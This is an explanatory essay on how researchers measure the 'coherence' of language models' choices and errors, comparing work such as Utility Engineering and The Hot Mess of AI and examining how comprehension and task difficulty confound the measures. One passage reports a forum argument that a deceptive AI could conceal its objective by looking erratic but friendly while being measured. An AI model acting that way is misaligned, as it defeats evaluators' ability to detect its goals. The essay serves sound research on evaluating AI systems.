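# Comparing the coherence of weaker and stronger AI models when task difficulty and understanding differ

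## What does it mean to say that one AI model is more coherent than another?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that when language models choose between options, larger models' choices fit a single ranking better than smaller models' choices do. However, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that on hard questions, larger models' errors are no more consistent from one attempt to the next than those of smaller models.

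Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a text plausibly. A "larger" model has more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The disagreement matters because it concerns how a very capable AI would go wrong. Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, read orderly choices as a sign that value systems have emerged in the models, including some values that nobody intended. Hägele and colleagues, who worked in a fellowship programme of the AI company Anthropic, expect failures on complex work to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The two groups use the word "coherence" but measure different properties, so both findings can be true.

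### Choices, cycles and repeated attempts

Researchers study a model's choices by repeatedly making it pick between two options. Mazeika and colleagues show the model two descriptions of the world, labelled A and B, and ask which it would prefer. One description might have the model receiving a pet parrot, and another might have AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers accept only the letter as an answer, so the model can't choose "neither" or "it depends".

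Each answer shows which of two options the model prefers, and coherence depends on whether the answers are consistent with one another. Suppose a model picks the parrot over the property right, the property right over a cure for malaria, and the cure over the parrot. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the three options can reproduce them. If the answers cover every pair and contain no cycles, one can assign each option a number so that the model always picks the option with the higher number. Economists call such a set of numbers a utility function. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. For the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the figure was below 1%.

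Position bias and choice noise both complicate measurements of coherence. Position bias is a tendency to pick the option in a given place, such as the first, regardless of its content. Researchers deal with it by showing each pair of options in both orders, so that a model that always answers "A" is counted as choosing each option half the time. Choice noise is random variation in how a model judges an option from one occasion to the next. Some of it arises because language models usually draw each piece of a reply at random from a list of likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

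Researchers also make use of that randomness through repeated sampling, in which they put the same question to the same model many times and look at the spread of the answers. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers for each question. Statisticians divide the error in such a collection into bias, which recurs in the same direction, and variance, which changes from attempt to attempt.

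Ann throws darts at a bullseye, and they all land 10 centimetres to the left of it. Her average squared miss is 100, and all of it is bias because every dart misses by the same distance in the same direction. Half of Ben's darts land 10 centimetres to the left and half 10 centimetres to the right. His average squared miss is also 100, but it is all variance because the average position of his darts is the bullseye. Half of Cara's darts hit the bullseye and half land 10 centimetres to the left. Her average squared miss is 50, of which 25 is bias (the average position of her darts is 5 centimetres off, and 5 squared is 25) and 25 is variance. Hägele and colleagues use the term error-incoherence for the share of the total that comes from variance, which is 0 for Ann, 1 for Ben and 0.5 for Cara. Cara is the most accurate of the three, but her errors are less coherent than Ann's and more coherent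 than Ben's.

For a language model, the bullseye is the right answer. A model that replies B on all 30 attempts when the answer is D is consistently wrong, like Ann's throws. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training the same kind of model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead use one trained model and vary the random draws used to generate its answers. On their multiple-choice knowledge tests, they also vary the worked examples that precede the question.

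Researchers can count the cycles in a model's preferences over any set of options, such as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. But measuring bias requires a correct answer, which a preference doesn't have. Researchers can therefore split a model's error into bias and variance only on tasks where what counts as correct is settled beforehand, such as an exam or a piece of code that must pass its tests.

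Three more terms describe what differs between a weak model and a strong one. Capability is a model's general level of performance. Mazeika and colleagues measure it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When Hägele and colleagues compare models of different sizes, they use the number of parameters, which they call an "imperfect proxy" for intelligence. Comprehension is narrower than capability. It is how reliably a model understands what the options or the task say, regardless of what it then prefers. Difficulty depends on both the task and the model attempting it. An exam question that a small model gets wrong nine times in ten may be routine for a large one, so giving two models the same task is a different experiment from giving them equally hard tasks.

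### Choice coherence, error-incoherence and goal coherence

Choice coherence is how well a model's choices between options fit one stable ranking. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. People who worry about AI risk mostly care about goal coherence, the degree to which one stable set of goals explains a system's behaviour, and they use the other two as evidence for it. This evidence can mislead, because a system can do well on one measure and badly on another.

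Ties aside, a program that always picks the option with the longer description has the highest possible choice coherence. Its choices never form a cycle, don't depend on the order in which the options are presented, and fit a ranking perfectly. But it has no goal coherence, because it ranks options only by word count and nothing else it does serves that ranking.

A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent under the bias-variance measure, because it has no variance and its error-incoherence is therefore 0. A critical 2026 forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, uses this example against the measure. In a forced-choice test that presents each pair of options in both orders, the same model shows no ranking. One commenter replied that very simple objects fall outside the range of interest, which is high capability. This is fair,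 but a claim about how coherence changes with scale also depends on the weak models. If some of them score as coherent because they are stuck on one answer, coherence will appear to fall with scale for a reason unrelated to the strong models.

Goal coherence can also come with high variance. Good rock-paper-scissors players choose their moves at random because an opponent could exploit any pattern. They pursue one goal as well as the game allows, yet scoring their moves against a single "correct" move would show a lot of variance. Another commenter on the same post raised this problem for optimal play in general, and added that useful search and exploration also vary from run to run.

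Error-incoherence can still be relevant to goals. A defender of the measure argued in the same discussion that a highly competent system with the wrong objective would know which action best serves that objective and take it every time, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures would then be some evidence that the system has no such objective. This argument doesn't cover a system that conceals its objective. The post's author replied that a deceptive system could look erratic but friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. Consistent errors also need not come from a goal. A model may err in the same direction every time because it lacks the ability to do better, and according to the post, such bias is little evidence of what the model is inclined to do.

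One member of the Hot Mess team accepted part of this in a reply under the post, agreeing that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" was a more exact name for what the team had measured. The team member also listed properties that "coherence" can suggest but that the team had not studied, such as how few errors a model makes and whether its errors within a single run resemble one another. The current version of the paper accordingly uses the term "error-incoherence".

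### The 2023 survey

The dispute predates both sets of measurements. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher who also co-wrote the Hot Mess paper, tested an assumption he saw behind many stories of AI catastrophe, that a more intelligent machine will also be more single-minded. His rival hypothesis was that intelligence makes an agent's behaviour less consistent, or, in his phrase, more of a "hot mess". Because there was no agreed way to measure intelligence or consistency, he asked people to judge both.

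Hägele and colleagues restate the design of Sohl-Dickstein's experiment in their paper. One subject listed machine-learning models, another non-human organisms, a third well-known humans, and a fourth institutions such as companies and governments, for a total of 60 entities. Five subjects then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. Fourteen people took part, one of whom both wrote a list and sorted the entities. Nobody sorted by both qualities, Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the subjects his hypothesis, and each sorter started from a randomly shuffled list.

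Rankers of intelligence were asked "How intelligent is this entity?" They were told that the question concerned capability and was "explicitly not about competence", so they should ignore, as far as they could, how well an entity used its intelligence. The coherence question was phrased in three ways that were supposed to mean the same thing: how well the entity's behaviour could be explained "as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", how well that behaviour matched "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". For machine-learning models, rankers were to consider behaviour on downstream tasks, the uses people put a model to after training.

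Within each of three groups (living creatures, human organisations and machine-learning models), the entities that one set of people ranked as more intelligent were those that the other set ranked as less coherent. The rankers agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which suggests that they did not all understand coherence in the same way. Sohl-Dickstein presented the exercise as a pilot with a small, like-minded group, and its results as suggestive.

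The wording may explain some of the disagreement. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* pointed out that the first two phrasings suggest an agent that wants one well-defined thing, and by that standard a thermostat will always be more coherent than Google. The third concerns parts that work against each other. The commenter's example was a person who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment, despite clear evidence that the approach does not work. Someone who skilfully pursues many unrelated aims would rank low in coherence under the first two phrasings and high under the third.

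A more important problem for comparing AI models is that the survey held no task fixed. The instruction about downstream tasks did not specify which tasks, so rankers had to imagine what each entity does. A government, which runs hospitals, fights wars and collects taxes, has far more occasions to contradict itself than a thermostat, which switches heating on and off. Rankers may have ranked entities with a wider range of activity as less coherent because they were, in effect, judging them on harder work.

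Early readers of the survey quickly noticed that we may mistake varied behaviour for incoherence, but they disagreed about the details. One suggested that we judge a thing by its behaviour in the places where we expect to find it, and that more intelligent things turn up in more kinds of places and behave in more ways there. Another disagreed that intelligent things live in more kinds of places. Amoebas live wherever people live, and ants inhabit a wider range of habitats than sloths, yet nobody thinks ants are cleverer for it. This reader thought that only the range of behaviour grows with intelligence.

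A related reply concerned the number of options an agent has. A more intelligent agent can consider and carry out more courses of action, which makes it harder to choose well. The gap between its best and typical performance therefore grows, and its mistakes begin to look like disorder. A person who heats the house with a window open seems muddled, while a thermostat that does the same seems only limited, because it could never have closed the window. Another reader suspected that rankers had judged how simple a thing is to describe. An oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water will never pull the lever, however dry it gets, but it feels coherent because a short description covers nearly everything it does.

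These replies were conjectures, and we can't use the survey to choose between them because it didn't record how demanding each entity's usual tasks are. But the replies show that the survey's result is compatible with the opposite conclusion. If clever entities ranked low only because they attempt more demanding tasks, they might rank as high as simple entities, or higher, when the tasks are equally demanding.

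Sohl-Dickstein had proposed measuring coherence instead of relying on opinions about it. He suggested checking, within a single field of tasks, how stable a model's performance is under small changes in a task's wording or in the random draws. The Hot Mess experiments follow that suggestion. In their February 2026 summary, Hägele and colleagues report an "inconsistent relationship" between model intelligence and error-incoherence.

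### Comprehension and difficulty as rival explanations

Measuring coherence has the same problem as relying on rankers. Models of different capability also differ in comprehension, and people tend to give stronger models harder tasks. Either difference can change a coherence score even when the model's goals, if it has any, stay the same.

Better comprehension usually makes choices look more orderly. A model that cannot follow the descriptions in a forced-choice test will answer more or less at random, and up to a quarter of its triples will be cycles. As its reading improves, those cycles disappear. But better reading can produce cycles as well. Consider three job offers:

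| Offer | Pay | Safety | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | best | middle | worst |
| Library | worst | best | middle |
| Factory | middle | worst | best |

A model that considers only pay will consistently rank the mine above the factory and the factory above the library. A model that considers all three columns, and picks whichever offer wins on two of them, will choose the library over the mine, the mine over the factory, and the factory over the library. The second model has understood more about the offers, but its preferences are circular.

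Harder tasks can also make a model look either less or more coherent. A harder task usually has more steps where the model can make mistakes, and the mistakes differ between attempts, so a strong model on hard tasks may look more erratic than a weak model on easy ones. But when a task is far beyond a model's ability, the model may stop trying different things and either repeat one wrong answer or stall. Hägele and colleagues saw something similar in small networks trained to imitate a step-by-step search for a minimum. Once the networks could no longer follow the path, they stagnated and their variance fell, which made them more coherent as measured by error-incoherence.

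## How can better understanding of the options make choices look more coherent?

*Utility Engineering* is still the main evidence that larger models choose more coherently, but it did not test whether the models understood the options. Its statistics would also look much the same whether a model's preferences had become firmer or the model had only become better at reading the options.

### The Utility Engineering experiments

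Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events. Some are about the model itself, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or spending six hours helping an author revise a novel. Others are about the wider world, such as an asteroid hitting the Earth or Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs. The researchers asked each model to choose between two descriptions ten times in one order and ten times in the other, then converted the 20 answers into a percentage. A model that picked the kayak 16 times preferred it with 80% confidence.

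Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, which is too many to ask about. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues give a default budget that works out to about 9,000 pairs. A program starts with a random selection, estimates how much the model values each outcome, and then asks mostly about outcomes whose estimates are close and which it has not compared often. These selections depend on the model's earlier answers, so two models answer different sets of questions.

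The estimates come from a Thurstone model, in which each option's value varies around an average. The researchers fit this model to most of the pairs, then check how often it predicts the more common answer on the pairs they held back. They did this for 18 open and 5 proprietary models and plotted the results against each model's MMLU score. The models ranged from versions of Qwen and Llama with around a billion parameters or fewer to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

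Models with higher MMLU scores were more decisive, meaning their average confidence was higher. They also produced fewer cycles, and the rate fell below 1% for the largest models. The fitted values predicted their held-back choices more accurately, and that accuracy had a 75.6% correlation with the MMLU score.

The team ran the same analysis on a program that picks A or B by coin flip. The fitted values predicted 50.3% of the coin-flipper's choices and 92.0% of GPT-4o's. Average confidence was 58.7% for the coin-flipper and 90.3% for GPT-4o. The coin-flipper's confidence is above 50% because 20 flips rarely split evenly, and the more common side gets about 59% on average. The paper gives cycle rates as logarithms, −0.484 for the coin-flipper and −1.61 for GPT-4o. If these are base 10, the rates are 33% and 2.5%. Independent coin flips should give 25%, so it is safer to use the logarithms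 to compare models than to convert them to rates.

This baseline shows that GPT-4o doesn't choose at random, but it can't show why a small model's choices are less coherent than GPT-4o's and more coherent than random ones. The small model might lack settled preferences, or it might have them but often misread the question. MMLU scores can't distinguish these explanations, because MMLU requires a model to read several answers and name the letter of the right one, which is similar to what the preference test requires.

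Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the question mattered. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, reworded the request, relabelled the options as Red and Blue or One and Two, and placed the question after long stretches of software-engineering text. The fitted values stayed much the same. But they report the rewording checks for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are among the models least likely to misread "You receive a kayak." They also compared the fitted values by correlation, which ignores scale. If a model read Korean less reliably than English, the gaps between its fitted values could all be half as large in Korean and the correlation would still be perfect.

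The team also acknowledges that, although the descriptions are meant to be news, the prompt doesn't specify the state of the world beforehand. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may therefore put a low value on the statement that cancer has been cured. The researchers found little distortion from this in practice, but they recommend giving all models the same starting point.

Some of their other tests require even more understanding. In one, the options include lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. An agent that maximises expected utility values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes. The gap between the models' valuations and that average shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −87.4%. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models behave more like expected-utility maximisers. But a model that handles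 probabilities badly would also misvalue lotteries, even if its preference for money were stable.

The trend itself has held up on newer models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from 10 providers, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to start on whatever it chose, for example by answering one of two Quora-style questions. Capability was measured with a broader index than MMLU, because many of these models already score near the top of MMLU. On the Quora-style questions, the correlation between capability and the cycle rate was −0.67, although it weakened when models with a strong position bias were left out. Capability also correlated at 0.51 with preference strength, defined as how far a model's estimated choice probabilities lie from 50%. Preference strength in this sense rises both when preferences grow stronger and when noise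 falls.

### How noise alone produces cycles

In Thurstone's model, the probability that someone picks option i over option j is

P(i over j) = Φ((u_i − u_j)/s)

Here u_i and u_j are the average values of the two options, and s is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between them. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations above the mean. If the options are equally good, each is chosen Φ(0) = 50% of the time. If one is better by s, it is chosen Φ(1), or about 84%, of the time, and if it is better by 2s, Φ(2), or about 98%. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, each outcome has its own noise, and s is the square root of the sum of the two variances.

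Suppose a researcher asks a model once about each pair among three options, A, B and C. Let a be the chance that it picks A over B, b the chance that it picks B over C, and c the chance that it picks A over C. There are two ways to get a cycle. The model can pick A over B, B over C and C over A, which happens with probability ab(1−c). Or it can pick B over A, C over B and A over C, which happens with probability (1−a)(1−b)c. The chance of a cycle is therefore

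ab(1−c) + (1−a)(1−b)c

This assumes that the noise is drawn separately for each question. If it were drawn once for each of the three values and kept for all three questions, the answers would always fit a ranking, so there would be no cycles.

Suppose a model values a New York apartment at 2, a horse at 1 and a kayak at 0. Only the noise s differs between the rows of the table. In each row, the probability of choosing the apartment over the horse equals the probability of choosing the horse over the kayak, because both gaps in value are 1.

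| Noise (s) | Apartment over horse, horse over kayak | Apartment over kayak | Average confidence | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 84% | 74% | 16% |
| 1 | 84% | 98% | 89% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 99.997% | 98% | 0.05% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

For s = 2, one kind of cycle has probability 0.691 × 0.691 × 0.159 = 0.076 and the other has probability 0.309 × 0.309 × 0.841 = 0.080, for a total of 0.156.

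If we treat the noise as misreading, the table describes one model at three levels of reading ability. Its preferences for the apartment, the horse and the kayak stay the same. Yet it becomes more decisive and its cycles almost vanish, a pattern that Mazeika and colleagues interpret as the emergence of values. A modest improvement in reading can also look like a dramatic improvement in coherence, because the cycle rate responds very unevenly to noise. Halving s from 2 to 1 cuts cycles by a factor of about 4, while halving it again cuts them by a factor of about 75.

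Asking each question repeatedly can also make choices look more coherent. Suppose the researcher asks about each pair 20 times, records the more common answer, and settles ties by a coin flip. With s = 2, the recorded answer for apartment against horse is right about 96% of the time, and the cycle rate falls from 16% to about 0.2%. A model that gives the less preferred answer almost a third of the time can thus look nearly free of cycles. Repetition only averages out mistakes that vary between attempts, so it doesn't correct a misreading that recurs every time.

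Whether a model looks coherent also depends on how much noise a researcher tolerates. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether choices fit a single ranking under two standards. The looser standard requires a model to agree with the ranking on every pair at least half the time, and the stricter one requires at least 90%. In the constructed example, the model meets the looser standard at all three noise levels but the stricter one only when s is 0.5, so it would go from failing to passing the stricter standard without any change in its ranking.

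### Weak preferences and poor reading

One might hope to estimate the noise and subtract it. But the formula contains only the ratio of the value gap to the noise. If we multiply all the values and the noise by the same number, every choice probability stays exactly the same. The two models in this second constructed example are therefore indistinguishable from their choices:

| Model | Values of apartment, horse, kayak | Noise (s) | Apartment over horse | Horse over kayak | Apartment over kayak |
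|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preferences, poor reading | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 69% | 69% | 84% |
| Weak preferences, careful reading | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.2 | 69% | 69% | 84% |

In statistical terms, the gap and the noise are not separately identified. Asking the same questions more often would make the 69% estimate more precise but would not help explain it. Giving each outcome its own noise, as Mazeika and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem either. It can show that choices involving the horse are noisier than those involving the kayak, but not whether this is because the description of the horse is confusing or because the model's preferences about horses really do vary.

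This distinction helps predict how models' choices will change as they improve. If the strong-preference model learns to read as well as the weak-preference one, its noise will fall from 2 to 0.2 and it will pick the apartment almost every time. The weak-preference model already reads well, so it will keep picking the apartment about 69% of the time unless its preferences change.

The same ambiguity affects how Mazeika and colleagues treat position bias. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. It always took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and always took the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering A, which would justify counting such answers as an even split. This is convincing for GPT-4o, because its choices changed sensibly with the sums. They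 found that averaging over the two orders improved the fit across a wide range of models. But a better fit doesn't establish that a small model is indifferent. If it answered A because it hadn't understood the descriptions, counting the answer as an even split would improve the fit too.

In the car example, researchers could also vary the sum of money and measure both the sum at which the model is indifferent and how quickly it switches from one option to the other around that point. Noise that is equally likely to push the choice either way makes the switch more gradual but doesn't move the indifference point.

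In an invented example, models X and Y are both indifferent between the car and $3,000. X takes the money 84% of the time when offered $4,000, and Y does so when offered $5,000. If value rises in proportion to dollars, s is $1,000 for X and $2,000 for Y, and the car is worth the same to both. Y's choices are less orderly, but a researcher would no longer mistake this for Y liking cars less.

This measures the noise in dollars but doesn't identify its cause. Y may misread the offer, or it may read the offer correctly but vary in how much it values a car. To tell these apart, researchers need to ask questions that have right answers about the same descriptions, such as which option includes a vehicle or which of two offers pays more, in the same format and in both orders. If Y answers these correctly 99% of the time, misreading is unlikely to explain much of its inconsistency. *Incoherent Values?*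 (2026) reports that some models order such options almost perfectly when asked directly but still have inconsistent preferences.

Researchers could also vary how hard the descriptions are to read while keeping their content fixed. If a model's choices become more decisive when the wording is simpler, its indecision came partly from trouble reading the descriptions. A model with weak preferences should not become more decisive. Researchers would need to compare choice percentages, because correlations between fitted values would hide the effect.

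Very unequal pairs can also help show whether a model is guessing. Almost any agent that cares about money will prefer $500,000 to $10, so a model that picks the $10 one time in ten is probably not expressing a close preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) allows for random guessing in its statistical model. With some probability α, the AI model flips a fair coin, and otherwise it compares the options' values. If α is 20%, it picks the better option at most 90% of the time, however large the gap in value. Ordinary noise sets no such limit, so a pattern of choices that levels off below 100% points to occasional guessing. But the paper introduced α because models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases and may state that they are picking at random. So α doesn't distinguish a model that guesses because it objects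 to the question from one that guesses because it can't follow it.

### More than one ranking

All these calculations assume that a model has one ranking and that noise occasionally obscures it. Chawla and colleagues tested this assumption, citing Mazeika and colleagues' analysis as an example of work that relies on it. They asked seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters about every pair among 50 items, with four wordings and in both orders. Two subjective tasks asked which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should kill. Two tasks with right answers asked which of two US cities has more inhabitants and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, the time it takes for half of a radioactive sample to decay.

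The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models violated this condition far more often than chance would explain, even with the wording and order fixed. In one case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

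Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with noise can explain the results. This holds if the noise is the same for every option, but not quite for the version that Mazeika and colleagues fit, where each outcome has its own noise. Suppose A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, and the model reads both without trouble, while C is worth 0 but has a confusing description that gives it a noise of 10. The model will pick A over B almost always, but A over C only 58% of the time. That violates the condition even though the model has one ranking, so a single badly worded option could account for some violations. But unequal noise can't explain the cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. In any Thurstone model, the option with the higher average value wins more than half the time, so the majority choices can't form a cycle.

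Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several internally consistent rankings, and that mixing them creates the cycles. They trace this to training on text by millions of authors with incompatible values. That is plausible for moral dilemmas but less so for city populations, which have only one correct order regardless of values. Yet on the city task, they estimate that Qwen 2.5 14B effectively uses about 3 rankings and OLMo 3 7B nearly 5, compared with 1 for Gemma 4 31B. The weaker models' extra rankings may well be different ways of guessing. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, though, because the smaller Gemma 3 12B also used a single ranking for cities.

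On isotopes, which Chawla and colleagues describe as the harder task, OLMo 3 7B is estimated to use a single ranking. A model can use one ranking because it knows the right answer or because it applies the same crude rule to every pair, and the number of rankings doesn't distinguish the two.

### Misreading that looks orderly

A model that doesn't understand the options can still have perfect choice coherence. Imagine one that always picks the option whose description contains the largest number. On Mazeika and colleagues' list, it would rank receiving $500,000 first, and it would rank spending six hours revising a novel above spending three hours on an infographic. Receiving $10, receiving 10 terabytes of cloud storage and a 10% fall in global poverty would tie. A kayak and an asteroid strike would also tie, because neither description contains a number. With a fixed rule for breaking ties,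 such as alphabetical order, this model would be completely decisive, and a Thurstone model would predict its choices almost perfectly.

What happens when such a model starts to understand what it is reading? Take the three work tasks from the list, which last one, three and six hours, and suppose that the model, insofar as it understands them, wants as little work as possible. The larger-number rule ranks six hours first, then three, then one. Understanding reverses this order. Let q be the share of answers in which the model still follows the number rule, separately for each question. Then a, b and c in the cycle formula all equal q, and the formula becomes

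q²(1−q) + (1−q)²q = q(1−q)

When q is 1, the model understands nothing and produces no cycles. When it understands one answer in ten, the cycle rate is 9%. When it understands half of them, the rate is 25%, the same as for random choice. Beyond that point, the model looks more coherent as its understanding improves, and the rate returns to 0 when it understands everything. This example is also constructed, and a model's two rankings will seldom be exact opposites, but it shows that measured coherence needn't rise steadily with comprehension. A researcher who compared only a model with q = 1 and a model with q = 0.5 would conclude that understanding makes preferences less coherent.

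We can't tell how many real models are like this, but small models can score very well on tests for preference cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports a transitivity score of 0.957 for Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, against 1.000 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and for OpenAI's frontier models. A weak model has little room to improve on such a test, and a high score doesn't show whether it understood the options or followed a simple rule.

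Random noise does not seem to fully explain the differences between small and large models. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted values of larger models resemble one another more than those of smaller models do. Under their default budget, each outcome appears in about 36 pairs on average and gets about 720 answers, so random variation between answers should largely average out. If small models had the same ranking as large ones and merely wavered more, their fitted values should still match those of the large models fairly well. They match less well, which suggests that the rankings differ, either because small models have different preferences or because they misread the options in consistent ways.

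Wang and colleagues found that when models chose between work tasks from 44 occupations, weaker models tended to agree more with other weaker models, and stronger models with other stronger ones. They suggest that strong and weak models may have been trained differently, or that some preferences emerge only in more capable models. Shared shortcuts among the weaker models could also produce this pattern. To test this, researchers would need pairs in which a likely shortcut favours one option and the meaning of the text favours the other, such as a 20% rise in global poverty against a gift of $10.

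## Can understanding be tested separately from preference?

Researchers have five checks for whether a model understands the options it chooses between. A model can pass any one of them without understanding the options, or fail it despite understanding them.

| Check | How a model could pass without understanding | How a model could fail despite understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Order options that differ in one respect | It follows a cue word such as "severe" | It prefers the option that the researchers consider worse |
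| Answer factual questions about each option | It finds the fact when asked but ignores it when choosing | The question is harder than the choice |
| Choose again after a rewording | It misreads every wording in the same way | The new wording changes the meaning a little |
| Choose again with positions swapped | It always picks the longer text | It values both options equally and breaks ties by position |
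| Answer the identical prompt again | It repeats the same mistake | It is nearly indifferent, so its answers vary |

Factual questions seem to be the cleanest test of understanding because the right answers don't depend on what the model wants, but they have to concern whatever the model's choice depends on, which researchers don't know beforehand. Wang and colleagues met this problem in a study with a different aim, in which 20 models labelled 514 Quora-style questions on 15 features, such as how obscene or ambiguous a question is. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is agreement by chance, the models scored 0.82 for obscenity but only 0.30 for ambiguity. Models strongly avoided questions they had labelled obscene, even when other models disagreed with the label. Two models with the same dislike of obscenity can therefore choose differently because they read a question differently.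 However, these labels have no answer key, so a model in the minority may have misread the question or may have stricter standards.

Rewording has a different weakness, because a model can misread a term that every version uses. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster, asks models to choose between financial portfolios, giving the expected return and the standard deviation (how widely the return tends to vary) of each. It presents the same choices in three wordings: ordinary sentences, a compact table-like format and a neutral paraphrase. One score is the share of cases in which a model that ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C. Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters scored 98%, 97% and 100% on the three wordings, and Qwen 3 with 8 billion scored 96%, 94% and 90%. The gap between the two sizes is 2 and 3 points in the first two wordings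 and 10 in the third, so a researcher who used only the paraphrase would report a much larger effect of size. But matching results across wordings wouldn't have shown that the models understood the choices, because all three wordings use the term "standard deviation", and a model that took it for a second kind of return would make that mistake every time.

### Ladders of options

*Incoherent Values?*, by Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar, builds an ordering check into an experiment on preferences. The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and varied one property of each to make a ladder of seven steps, from least to most desirable. For example, the steps might run from a poor generator to an excellent one. They left out sums of money, which differ only in quantity, and yes-or-no events such as the abolition of the US Electoral College, which have no intermediate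 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the steps around the original outcome, which became step four, and human validators identified 35 ladders that needed revision. This process produced 146 ladders.

GPT-5.5 then audited the ladders in three ways. It saw every pair of steps within a ladder in both orders, and had to prefer the intended step at least 95% of the time. It also had to put all seven steps, shuffled, into exactly the intended order. Finally, it judged ten times whether each step changed only the stated property. The researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed all three tests, but the last test allowed inconclusive verdicts. Only 9 of the 146 ladders got a clean verdict on every step, so at least 91 of the final 100 contain a step that GPT-5.5 didn't clearly confirm. The researchers warn that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

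Each model under test then chose between steps of the same ladder. Its within-ladder accuracy is the share of these choices that match the intended order. Each model also compared each of the seven steps with 30 fixed statements about other matters, ten times in each order, which gives a curve of seven win rates for every ladder and statement. If a model values each step at least as much as the one below, the curve should never fall. Strict monotonicity is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall. A curve of 0%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 45%, 80% and 100% fails because it drops from 50% to 45%.

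Across 16 model configurations, within-ladder accuracy averaged 97.3% and strict monotonicity averaged 59.5%. The last column below gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, even if they dip in places.

| Model | Within-ladder accuracy | Strict monotonicity | Upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
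| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| Ministral 3B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 83.6% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 orders the steps of a ladder almost perfectly but keeps to that order in only 41.3% of its curves. The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B makes about four times as many mistakes within ladders but keeps to the order in 60.0% of its curves. Letting models reason in writing before they answered raised this share, called strict monotonicity, by 17 points for GPT-5.4, 20 for Mini and 33 for Nano. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size, and that coherence doesn't simply grow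 with capability. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. The researchers also allowed different amounts of reasoning, capping replies at 150 or 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models and at 3,000 for Opus.

### What within-ladder accuracy measures

The researchers argue that ambiguity in the ladders can't explain the dips, because the same models order the steps almost perfectly when shown them side by side. This shows that models can usually tell the steps apart when comparing them directly, but in the second kind of choice, the model sees only one step. Someone who reads descriptions of a mild and a moderate recession together can easily say which is worse. If the same person reads only about "a moderate recession" and has to weigh it against losing a friend, the word "moderate" may not affect the answer. Models could have the same trouble, so high within-ladder accuracy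 doesn't establish that they grasp how good or bad a step is on its own.

The check also depends on preference, because both kinds of choice ask which state of the world the model would *prefer*. Within-ladder accuracy therefore measures agreement with an order that GPT-5.5 endorsed, and a model that understands a ladder but disagrees with its order scores lower. This is unlikely to matter for generators, but it could for the 29 of the 100 ladders that concern US politics and policies. A question such as "Which option describes the deeper recession?" would test comprehension without asking for a preference.

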